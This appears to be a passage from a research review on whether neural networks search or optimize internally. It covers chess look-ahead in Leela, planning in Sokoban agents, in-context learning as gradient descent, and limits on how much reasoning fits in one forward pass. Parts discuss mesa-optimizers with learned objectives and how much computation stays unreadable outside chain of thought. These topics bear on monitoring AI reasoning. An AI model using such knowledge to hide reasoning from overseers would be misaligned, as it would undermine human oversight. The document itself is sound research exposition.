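Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer puzzles and sorted them by which moves land on the same square. This sorting matters because 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used begin with a move to a square where the opponent then captures, compared with 47% before filtering. Head L12H12 has its largest effect when the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

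The landing square of the fifth move also affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured the piece played on the third move, and almost absent when the fifth move recaptured on the same square. The third move showed the same pattern, as far as the data allow comparison. This suggests that one mechanism applies at several depths, as a compact search would need, rather than separate rules for each. By the seventh move, the player's fourth, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one.

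The network also has specialised heads. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. A general search would not obviously need separate heads for the two cases, although a network could well learn shortcuts for checkmates alongside a general search.

To find out whether the network represents rival lines together, Cruz looked for puzzles with two lines, A and B, whose first moves each had a probability of at least 0.3. The network also had to assign high probability to the continuations of both lines, and the player's moves had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of B's first move made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often did the same, so the probability of choosing A depends on information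 about where B leads.

This is the most direct evidence that the network represents more than one option, but it doesn't show that the layers compare them. Move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's score doesn't change. For example, if A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%, a patch that lowers B's score by 1 raises A to 63% after the final softmax. The result therefore shows that B's score depends on B's continuation, but the softmax alone could explain the rise in A's probability. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz plots. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

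### Right moves that the last layer drops

Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to Leela's network to see which move it would play if it stopped at each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling those layers apply. The resulting players get stronger with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network. More than half of the gain comes in the last few layers.

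Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output, and if the full network would have found each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier ones were on the board. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, or about 37 forgotten for every 100 solved.

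In 87.3% of these positions, the solution involves a sacrifice. Most of the right moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The look-ahead in forgotten puzzles resembles that in solved ones. Intervening on the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. The probe found this square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In a subset where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, cutting the single weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases. Look-ahead therefore helped rank the right move first before later computation replaced it. In 63.4% of all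 forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, so the final feed-forward part must have displaced it.

To find out what the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues used measures such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish. For a measure $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they computed the average change that the layer's preferred moves would cause,

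$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s'_m) - c(s)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer, $s$ is the position and $s'_m$ is the position after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, the result is 11. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

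They then used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate which direction of change in the activations would make the final policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they added a vector in this direction, half as long as a typical activation. The network then played the right line in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Vectors in random directions helped far less.

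Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. The steering result alone is weaker evidence, because the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and attacks, so steering towards aggression should raise the score even where there was no earlier solution to restore. The evidence that the network had found the right move comes from the middle layers, and the steering mainly supports the explanation for why that move disappeared. The causal tests cover one network, although other Leela networks also lose solutions found in their middle layers.

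The training target doesn't explain the failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the second-to-last layer's policy would have given a lower loss than the final policy. These positions were probably absent from the training games, and the last layer helps on solved puzzles. A preference for safe moves could therefore lower the loss on ordinary games and still be wrong on the forgotten puzzles.

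In these cases, a researcher who had found the look-ahead in a mate in two would have wrongly expected the network to play the mate. Finding a mechanism doesn't establish that the network will choose a move, even if the mechanism is shown to raise that move's probability. A blunder also doesn't show that look-ahead was missing. Some of the tactical blunders by ChessBench's network could therefore occur because later layers override a correct line.

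### Whether Leela's network searches

The first requirement of the three-part test is that a system represents several options, and there is reasonable evidence of this in a narrow set of positions. Cruz's patching results for rival lines are hard to explain if the network represents only the move it will play. The forgotten puzzles add little evidence, because different moves could lead at different layers even if the network represents only one favoured move at a time.

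The evidence that the network compares lines is incomplete. In puzzles with two good lines, a move's score depends on information about its continuation, and the heads that follow piece movements suggest that the network works out some consequences of a future move. If it computes each score from a representation of where the move leads, the softmax would be enough to compare the scores. But none of these studies located a value for each line, changed those values, and checked that the choice switches when the other line's value becomes higher. The network could therefore still be using a rule about present features of h4.

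Another result suggests that the network doesn't compare moves well within one forward pass. When the network was given the positions after each move as input, its value output was better for the right move than for the move it played in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The policy output doesn't fully use evaluations that the same network can produce one move later, as in the few positions that Miłosz and colleagues examined in a related network.

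The test also requires the action to depend on the comparison. Look-ahead clearly changes the move probabilities, and in solved puzzles, removing it can make the right move much less likely. In forgotten puzzles, it influences the scores but doesn't decide the move. Leela's network has therefore learned to look ahead in some hard positions, contrary to the strictest version of the heuristics view. The network hasn't been shown to meet every requirement of the test, and it may do so in some positions but not in others.

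### Sokoban agents that form plans

Sokoban agents provide stronger evidence of comparison, but their training is less like next-token prediction. The agent, a recurrent network called DRC, learns from reward. It gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It has no built-in search and no recorded solutions to copy. Because it can only push boxes, one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

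Bush and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next enter each square and the direction in which a box will next leave it. A probe that reads the activations at a single square did almost as well as one that also reads its neighbours, so the network stores its plan square by square, in the same layout as the board. The plans emerged during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time.

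In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested how far ahead such plans reach. On hard levels, their probe correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Half of the training levels take no more than 30 steps to solve, so the plan can be longer than the full solution to an ordinary level.

The researchers also edited the activations to change the direction that the probe decoded for a box. The agent then pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. The edits tended to fail where the push would have trapped a box. Editing the agent's own planned path had much less effect, at 7.1%, so the plan that controls behaviour is mainly a plan for the boxes. When the researchers stopped inserting a poor plan, the agent usually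 formed a better one and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The network updates its state a fixed number of times per step, but it can get more updates by taking more steps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which leaves the puzzle unchanged and reduces its reward by 0.1 per step. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2024 that this circling gives the network time to improve its plan.

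Most circles start in the first five steps of a level, before the agent has made many irreversible pushes. The agent's plans are less accurate when a circle starts than at comparable moments, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false predictions) of 51% compared with 68%. Plans improve faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with pauses of the same length, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

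In a further experiment, new agents had an extra action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents used this action, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same. We would expect this if the agents needed the time rather than the movement. Some circles may still be accidental.

Six extra steps lower the score by 0.6 points, and finishing a level adds 10. If we count only this bonus, waiting raises the expected score when it increases the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. Forced waiting at the start raised the success rate by 4.7% on average, with larger gains on harder levels, so an agent does best if it waits selectively. The extra time also changed the agent's early pushes. On levels that it solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about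 four steps too early when it did not wait.

Improvement with time is consistent with search, but also with local rules gradually repairing a single plan. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the waiting time the agent needed on a level didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore.

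### A choice between two routes

Taufeeque and colleagues' later work on path channels gives a different answer because they traced the computation through the weights. They built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one down and then right, the other right and then down. The network extended both routes at the same time, with similar strengths at first. Within two steps of the game, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other at the square where they split. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which is direct evidence that the represented options compete.

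The network can also store a plan outside this competition until it is needed. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second box's movement until the first box has passed. Suppression acts only among the short-term channels, so the current plan doesn't erase the later one.

These findings also suggest that the earlier probe for a plan's value failed because the network represents a route's value as a strength at each square rather than as one number for the whole plan. This strength doesn't include a penalty for longer routes, although the reward does. The network usually picks the shorter route because it extends every route by only a few squares per update, so a short one tends to connect the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

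The Sokoban agent meets the three-part test for search, at least over parts of routes. It represents two routes before it settles on one, their strengths compete, and the outcome determines which way it pushes the box. It compares routes by a crude standard that reflects whether a route is blocked and how well it connects. It prefers short routes because of a race between routes, not because it calculates their length. The agent also meets much of Bush and colleagues' stricter requirement that it evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, because its weights encode where a push takes a box and reduce the strength of pushes into walls.

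The agent also gives some support to the argument that a compact search generalises. It trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its output module can't process other sizes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that module with probes. Without retraining, the rest of the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions and 221 of 486 that fitted the original size. In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. The same local step works on much larger boards, but long routes fade without the stronger weights.

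These results don't transfer directly to transformers that predict text, which lack the Sokoban agent's recurrent state and can't reuse one learned step in every layer. The agent was also trained with reward, which directly encouraged reaching distant goals. The 2024 paper reports that a ResNet, a layered network without a recurrent state, also represents plans that affect its actions, so recurrence may not be necessary for holding a plan. However, the evidence for competition between routes comes from the recurrent agents. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four more recurrent agents that they trained independently.

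They go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, citing its internal planning and its learned value function. They note that this function leaves out the training reward's penalty for each step, but that the difference is harmless. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must represent its objective explicitly. The Sokoban agent represents its targets explicitly, and the strengths of its routes can be read from individual channels, but its preference for short routes exists only in how fast routes grow. Whether the agent meets the definition depends on whether an objective can be explicit when part of it is built into the search procedure.

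## The view that the network learns from its context by optimization

The Sokoban agent compares routes for a box, but a transformer might also run an internal optimization that doesn't compare actions. As it reads a sequence, it would fit a small model to what it has seen so far and use that model to predict what comes next. The fitted model would exist only in the activations. This view offers an explanation of in-context learning, the ability of language models to adapt to examples in their prompt without any change to their weights.

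Suppose a prompt shows the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The network could use the rule $y = wx$, adjust $w$ to reduce the prediction error until the rule fits the pairs, and output 6. Researchers have called both this and internal planning mesa-optimization, because in both cases training produces a network that runs its own optimization. But a network that adjusts one value of $w$ step by step never represents several options, so it fails the three-part test for search. Its objective is also close to the training loss, so it gives less reason to worry about an agent that pursues red things instead of doors.

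### A gradient step in one attention layer

Let the loss on the pairs be half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad L'(w) = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

If $w$ starts at 0, the slope is $(0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2 = -10$. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times the slope from $w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.2$, the new weight is $0 - 0.2 \times (-10) = 2$, which predicts $y = 2x$ exactly.

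An attention layer can produce the same prediction, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Their construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax normally applied to the attention weights. Each pair occupies one token position. The attention weight for pair $i$ is $x_i x_q$, where $x_q$ is the new input, and the information the layer brings in from that position is $\eta(y_i - w_0 x_i)$, where $w_0$ is the starting weight. The layer adds up the products:

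$$\sum_i \eta\,(y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i x_q = -\eta\,L'(w_0)\,x_q.$$

The right-hand side is the change that one gradient step makes to the prediction for $x_q$. With $x_q = 3$ and $w_0 = 0$, the attention weights are 3 and 6, the values are 0.4 and 0.8, and the sum is $1.2 + 4.8 = 6$. The layer outputs the right answer without explicitly representing $w = 2$.

The step size of 0.2 gives the exact answer here because it equals $1/\sum_i x_i^2$, or 1/5. The pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, but the same step size gives them $w = 8$ instead of 2. The step size is part of the layer's fixed weights, so training can only find a value that works well on average.

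### Trained networks on synthetic data

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems. Each problem used a new linear rule with ten input variables. The layer received ten examples of the rule and had to predict the output for an eleventh example.

The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions responded to changes in the input in almost the same way. Both got worse at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the trained weights with the constructed ones without raising the loss. Averaging the weights of two different algorithms would usually produce a layer that carries out neither well, so this is strong evidence that the layer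 had learned the gradient step.

Networks with several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. One step size rarely suits every direction in the input. If the squared inputs add up to 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a step of 0.2 removes the whole error in the weight for the first direction but only 10% for the second. A variant of gradient descent called GD++ also transforms the inputs at each step to even out such differences, and it matched the trained networks closely. With five layers, however, the same simple averaging of the weights raised the loss. The match was also weaker with softmax attention and the normalisation that standard transformers use.

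In text, inputs and outputs don't come already paired at one position. When the researchers put each input and its output in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the network's performance improved, its first layer began to mix each token with its neighbour. The researchers interpret this as the first layer copying each pair into one position so that the second layer can take the gradient step.

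These networks were trained to learn from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the next token. The tokens were vectors, and in the simplest task each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network had to infer it from the context. The loss was squared error, since the tokens were continuous.

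A single linear layer again learned the gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, replacing the 3,200 numbers in each attention head with 16 caused almost no loss of accuracy. Standard seven-layer transformers seemed to divide the work between layers. The first layer copied the previous token into the current position, and a probe could recover the next token with increasing accuracy from later layers. Replacing softmax with linear attention made little difference from the second layer onwards if the vectors had enough dimensions, but it changed the first layer's behaviour.

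The evidence is weaker for the standard transformers, because a probe would find the answer more easily in later layers of any network that computes it gradually. The transformers' errors also fell with context length much like those of a multi-layer construction run for seven steps. The match is more impressive because the construction's settings were chosen for accuracy rather than to imitate the network. But least squares, which the construction approximates, is the ideal method for the simplest task, so other good methods would have similar errors.

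One mistake the networks made supports the proposed mechanism better than their accurate predictions do, because nothing in the regression task rewards it. After training on sequences, the networks received regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The copying layer pairs every two neighbouring tokens, so it treats $x_2$ as if it followed from $y_1$. Prediction error first rose and then fell as the examples accumulated, and least squares with the same false pairs showed the same pattern.

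### When training finds the gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved conditions under which next-token training leads one linear attention layer to this solution. In their sequences, each coordinate keeps its size but rotates by a fixed angle at every step. The result depends on the distribution of the first token. If the token's coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to a layer that performs one gradient step from a starting weight of zero. The proof assumes that the network's own weights start in a suitable diagonal pattern, though simulations with random starting weights gave similar results.

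Even then, the layer may predict badly. With a long context, its prediction for a coordinate is $c x^2$ times the true value, where $x$ is the coordinate's starting value and $c$ is the learned step size. Training minimises the average of $x^2(cx^2 - 1)^2$, which gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}.$$

For starting values from a standard normal distribution, this is 3/15, or 0.2. Since $x^2$ averages 1, the prediction averages a fifth of the true value. Large coordinates dominate the loss and need a small step, which is too small for the others. If every sequence starts with only one non-zero coordinate of a fixed size, the same step size works for all of them and the prediction is correct.

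Zheng and colleagues also state that without the condition on the first token, training generally doesn't produce a plain gradient step. They prove this only for the case in which every coordinate of the first token is 1. In simulations of that case, the layer seemed to learn gradient descent with transformed inputs, so it may still have been optimizing. The proofs don't cover deeper networks, which could take several steps.

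### The dispute over large language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues argued that pretrained language models do something similar. They showed that attention can be rewritten in a form that resembles gradient descent, and reported that learning from examples in the prompt behaves much like fine-tuning, in which further training changes the weights.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that much of the supporting evidence comes from networks trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. They also compared the construction with the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B. At that scale, the construction would make over 99.99% of the entries in some attention matrices zero, but the real matrices are far denser. This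 second objection is weaker than it looks, because a network that stored $x$ and $y$ along rotated directions would have dense matrices and still take the same step.

Their argument from order is stronger. Swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) doesn't change the sum in the gradient, so the step stays the same. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied. They also found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's outputs differently than fine-tuning on them did. These results count against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on all the examples. They don't rule out that some layers do something similar, because the mask keeps early positions from using later examples, which could make an approximate version of gradient descent sensitive to order.

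*From Words to Numbers*, a 2024 study that gave regression problems to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, described the question as still debated. Another explanation involves induction heads, which find an earlier passage similar to the current one and predict what followed it. Yin and Steinhardt, cited in *When Context Sticks* (2026), compared these with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. They found that in larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. Such a head could help the model recognise a task it already knows, such as translation into French, without fitting anything new by gradient descent.

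### Learning to act from records of learning

The networks above predict numbers or text. To get a policy that learns from its context, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on records of other agents learning. They ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each agent's observations, actions and rewards, from its early blunders to its final skill. The transformer then learned to predict the next action, with the loss

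$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it. This is behavioural cloning, with no requested return in the input. But the history covers several episodes, or attempts at the task, and the recorded agent gets better from one to the next. To predict its actions well, the network has to predict the improvement too.

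One task, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows only its own position and has 20 steps per episode to find the goal. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of these appeared in training. With its weights frozen and no demonstrations, the transformer improved on new tasks over successive episodes until it was close to optimal. It matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in a 3D water maze. RL² is a method that learns to adapt by acting in the environments during training.

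A control network trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to explore or improve. When both networks received a record of a mediocre policy in Dark Room, the control continued at about that level, while the other network improved until it was nearly optimal. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four episodes. The ability to improve therefore depends on training data that shows learning and on a context long enough to include it.

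The transformer also needed less experience than the agents it imitated, partly because many of those agents had pooled the experience of parallel copies, while each record covered only one copy. Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on every tenth episode from an agent without parallel copies, and it again learned faster than that agent. The agent improves more between consecutive recorded episodes when nine in ten are missing, and the network learns to predict those larger improvements.

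The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*) is trained instead to predict the best action in a given state, which the researchers supply during training because they know the task. Its context is a set of past interactions with the task, which can be random. In a 10-by-10 Dark Room with goals absent from training, the network received random interactions with an average return of 1.1 and then averaged 61.5. A network trained by Algorithm Distillation did worse with random data because it had learned to improve on the behaviour in its context rather than to go straight to the best action.

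The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also explores, although nobody trained it to. On a choice among five slot machines, it did as well as standard algorithms designed for exploration. The cross-entropy loss explains why. At its minimum, the probability of action $a$ given the data $D$ is

$$P(a \mid D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,P(a \text{ is best in } \tau),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the possible tasks. If the data leaves a 70% chance that machine 1 is the best and a 30% chance that machine 2 is, the network plays machine 1 70% of the time. As the results come in, the probabilities change and it settles on one machine. This amounts to posterior sampling, a known method that draws a possible task according to its probability and acts as if that task were the real one.

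Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence for a network that fits its training distribution exactly. For tasks with several steps, the proof requires a slightly different training procedure. The past actions in the context must also depend only on what is in the record, not on hidden knowledge of the task. The network can then use its own past actions without the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

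The method requires known best actions, which limits its use, but a version trained on the actions of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents did about as well in Dark Room. That version still beat Algorithm Distillation when both used the same training data.

Both papers measure only behaviour, which simple learned rules might also produce. For instance, when the context in Dark Room includes a visit to the goal, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer goes straight there, but the rule "go where the reward was" would be enough to produce this behaviour. Improvement with frozen weights is therefore not evidence of gradient descent or search inside the network.

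Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, connect the two lines of work. They consider language models that improve their answers after seeing earlier attempts with scores, and construct attention weights that combine the attempts in proportion to their scores. This resembles REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. The correspondence is in the direction the activations move, and it is exact only under simplifying conditions. As with the gradient step for regression, the construction shows what attention can do but doesn't establish whether a pretrained model does it.

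## The view that the search happens in the generated text

On this view, a language model lists and compares its options in a chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, and each forward pass contributes only a small step. Every token it generates becomes part of the context for the next forward pass. The text therefore changes the model's later activations while its weights stay the same, as with in-context learning.

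### A fixed number of steps per token

The main argument for this view is that a network's depth limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in one forward pass. Suppose checking a line of play takes 60 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the network's layers can carry out 20 such steps. The network can't finish in one pass, but it can finish in three if it writes down its result after every 20 steps, because each written result enters again at the first layer and the network can use the same weights for the next 20.

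Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between points that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. An elementary operation takes at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, since the additions can run in parallel as pairs, then pairs of pairs. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate by hand an upper bound of

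$$11{,}322 + 20\,\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum context length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20 operations to the chain, while each written token allows a whole further pass. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens could contain more than 11 million operations in sequence, with no unreadable stretch longer than 11,662.

Much of this depth goes into adding up long vectors, so it doesn't correspond to thousands of steps of reasoning. The depth is also an upper limit on what any weights could compute, and a trained model may compute far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that an ordinary program can solve efficiently can't be solved by any shallow network of reasonable size. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, where each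 action leads to new states with known probabilities. This is evidence against a model solving large planning problems in one pass, but it doesn't rule out comparing three chess moves.

### Several candidates at one token position

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a separate obstacle. At each token position, a layer applies its weights once, to one vector. To evaluate three candidate moves from that vector in parallel, the network needs three copies of the evaluating circuit in its weights, each working on a different part of the vector. Each additional move requires another copy, which must also be learned in training.

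Writing avoids the duplication, because a model that writes "A wins a pawn" and then "B loses the queen" can use the same circuit twice. Roger's point is weaker when the input already gives each option its own position. For example, Leela's network, which looks ahead in some chess positions, has an input position for each square of the board. The vertices in a graph problem also have their own tokens, so graph problems are a good way to test how much search fits into the layers.

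### Reachable sets that grow from layer to layer

A graph consists of vertices joined by edges, which are one-way here. The network receives a list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. If several edges leave the start, the network has to use edges further away to determine which one leads to the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) found that a small transformer trained to find paths in trees uses backward chaining. It starts at the goal and moves up the tree from each vertex to its parent through the transformer's successive layers. Each vertex has at most one parent, so backward chaining on a tree takes several steps in sequence without comparing any options.

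Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs in which a vertex can have several incoming edges. They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. Its accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. A network trained on these was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% at five. When the training graphs covered all distances up to 20 equally and offered no useful shortcuts, accuracy was at least 96% at every distance. Another network, trained on distances up to 12, was still 96% accurate at 14 steps but only 67% at 16.

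To learn how the successful network worked, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which ones affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each of those weights carried. The results fit an algorithm they call path merging, in which each vertex's token position stores the set of vertices reachable from that vertex. If the position for vertex 1 records that 3 is reachable, and the position for vertex 3 records that 5 is reachable, the next layer can merge the two sets and record that 5 is reachable from 1. A set can double in size at every layer, so six layers could in theory cover 64 vertices. The analysis found an unbroken series of such merges along the correct path in 92 to 99% of examples, depending on the distance, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network.

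This comes close to passing the three-part test for search within a single forward pass. A reachable set represents where an option leads, and the option's value is yes or no, depending on whether the set contains the goal. But the analysis followed only the correct path from start to goal. It is a plausible hypothesis that the network does the same for the branches it rejects, since a layer applies the same weights at every position.

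Larger graphs were much harder to learn. Among eight-layer networks, the share of training runs that mastered the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size approached 50 vertices. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, networks with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters showed no clear relation between parameter count and the amount of training needed. Eight layers should be enough for path merging on graphs of this size, so the obstacle was learning the algorithm rather than having too few layers.

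### What the layers allow and what training finds

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove how far a transformer of a given depth could look ahead. They start with depth-first search, which moves from vertex to vertex along unexplored edges and goes back when it reaches a dead end. The network writes each vertex it visits as a token. Suppose that vertex 1 leads to 2 and 3, vertex 2 is a dead end, and vertex 3 leads to the target, 4. The network may then write 1, 2, 1, 3, 4.

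Two layers are enough for one step of this search. One attention head gives a score of, say, 2 to every vertex that the current one leads to, and cancels the score if the vertex already occurs in the text. Another head gives a score of 1 to the vertex from which the search arrived. Vertex 2 leads to no new vertex, so the search returns to vertex 1, which has the highest score. There, the score for vertex 2 is cancelled because the text already contains it, and the search moves to vertex 3, which has a score of 2. Each forward pass repeats the same step, and the text holds the record of what the search has tried.

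With more layers, the network can also check before each move whether an unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a limited distance. For $k \ge 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a network that looks ahead

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 33 for eight. Each additional layer roughly doubles the distance by combining what earlier layers found, much as in path merging. In the example, three layers are enough to establish that 3 is one step from the target. The network can go there directly and write 1, 3, 4. Extra layers can thus replace some of the written search.

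The theorem has several conditions:

- Attention is unmasked, so every position can use every other. An ordinary language model reading a list of edges can't use a later edge when it processes an earlier one.
- The look-ahead answers only whether the target is within reach. It doesn't pick the nearest option or weigh one good outcome against another.
- The vectors grow with the number of vertices, and the researchers set the weights by hand.

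Ma and Sojoudi do prove that training can produce depth-first search, but only for the two-layer network without the extra look-ahead. They fix the first layer in advance and use training data consisting of one graph shape with its vertices relabelled in every possible way. The theorem shows that having few layers doesn't by itself rule out looking many steps ahead. It doesn't establish whether a language model trained on text learns anything similar, and they expect large trained models to search in a more approximate way.

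An experiment suggests that training produces much shallower searches than the layers allow. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks on star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave one centre, to name the first vertex on the branch that ends at the target. Each network was trained on a single branch length, with only the correct answer as the training signal. A transformer with eight layers learned to solve branches of three steps but not four, and adding layers or attention heads didn't help. The theorem's figure of 33 doesn't strictly apply to this transformer, because its attention masks later tokens and the theorem assumes no such mask, but three steps is still far below 33.

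Much bigger models did only slightly better. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they tested it with its written reasoning switched off. It reached five steps without examples and seven with examples in the prompt. Even these results rest on a lenient criterion, since a model counts as reaching a depth if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

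Models trained on five-step problems also beat chance at six, seven and eight steps, although models trained directly on those lengths learned nothing. The layers could therefore carry out more steps than models could learn through direct training. At eight steps, the whole procedure must work to produce a correct answer, and a partly working version barely reduces the loss. Saparov and colleagues' training data included short distances, which let a network learn a short search first and then extend it. Ordinary text also mixes easy problems with hard ones, so pretraining may help in a similar way, but GPT-5.4's results suggest that it doesn't help much on this task.

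When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write the route back from the target, the models solved branches of twenty steps after only 20 training updates. This is good evidence that generating text helps when a model has too few sequential steps. It is weaker evidence about search because, as in a tree, the route back never forks, so a model can write it without ever considering a second branch.

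Writing out the steps helps less when they involve choices. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next step of a depth-first search. A three-layer network could learn this on every graph size they tried, but it needed more training on larger graphs, and bigger networks didn't make the task easier to learn. Writing reduces the network depth each step needs, but the network still has to find an unvisited neighbour in a long list of edges, and one wrong step becomes part of the context for all later ones.

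### Language models without written reasoning

Alex Mallen ran an early test of comparison in language models on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023. The model had to name the item with the highest value in a list. Each item consisted of a position and some digits, and its value was the digit at that position, counting from zero. For example, (1, [2, 3, 1]) has a value of 3.

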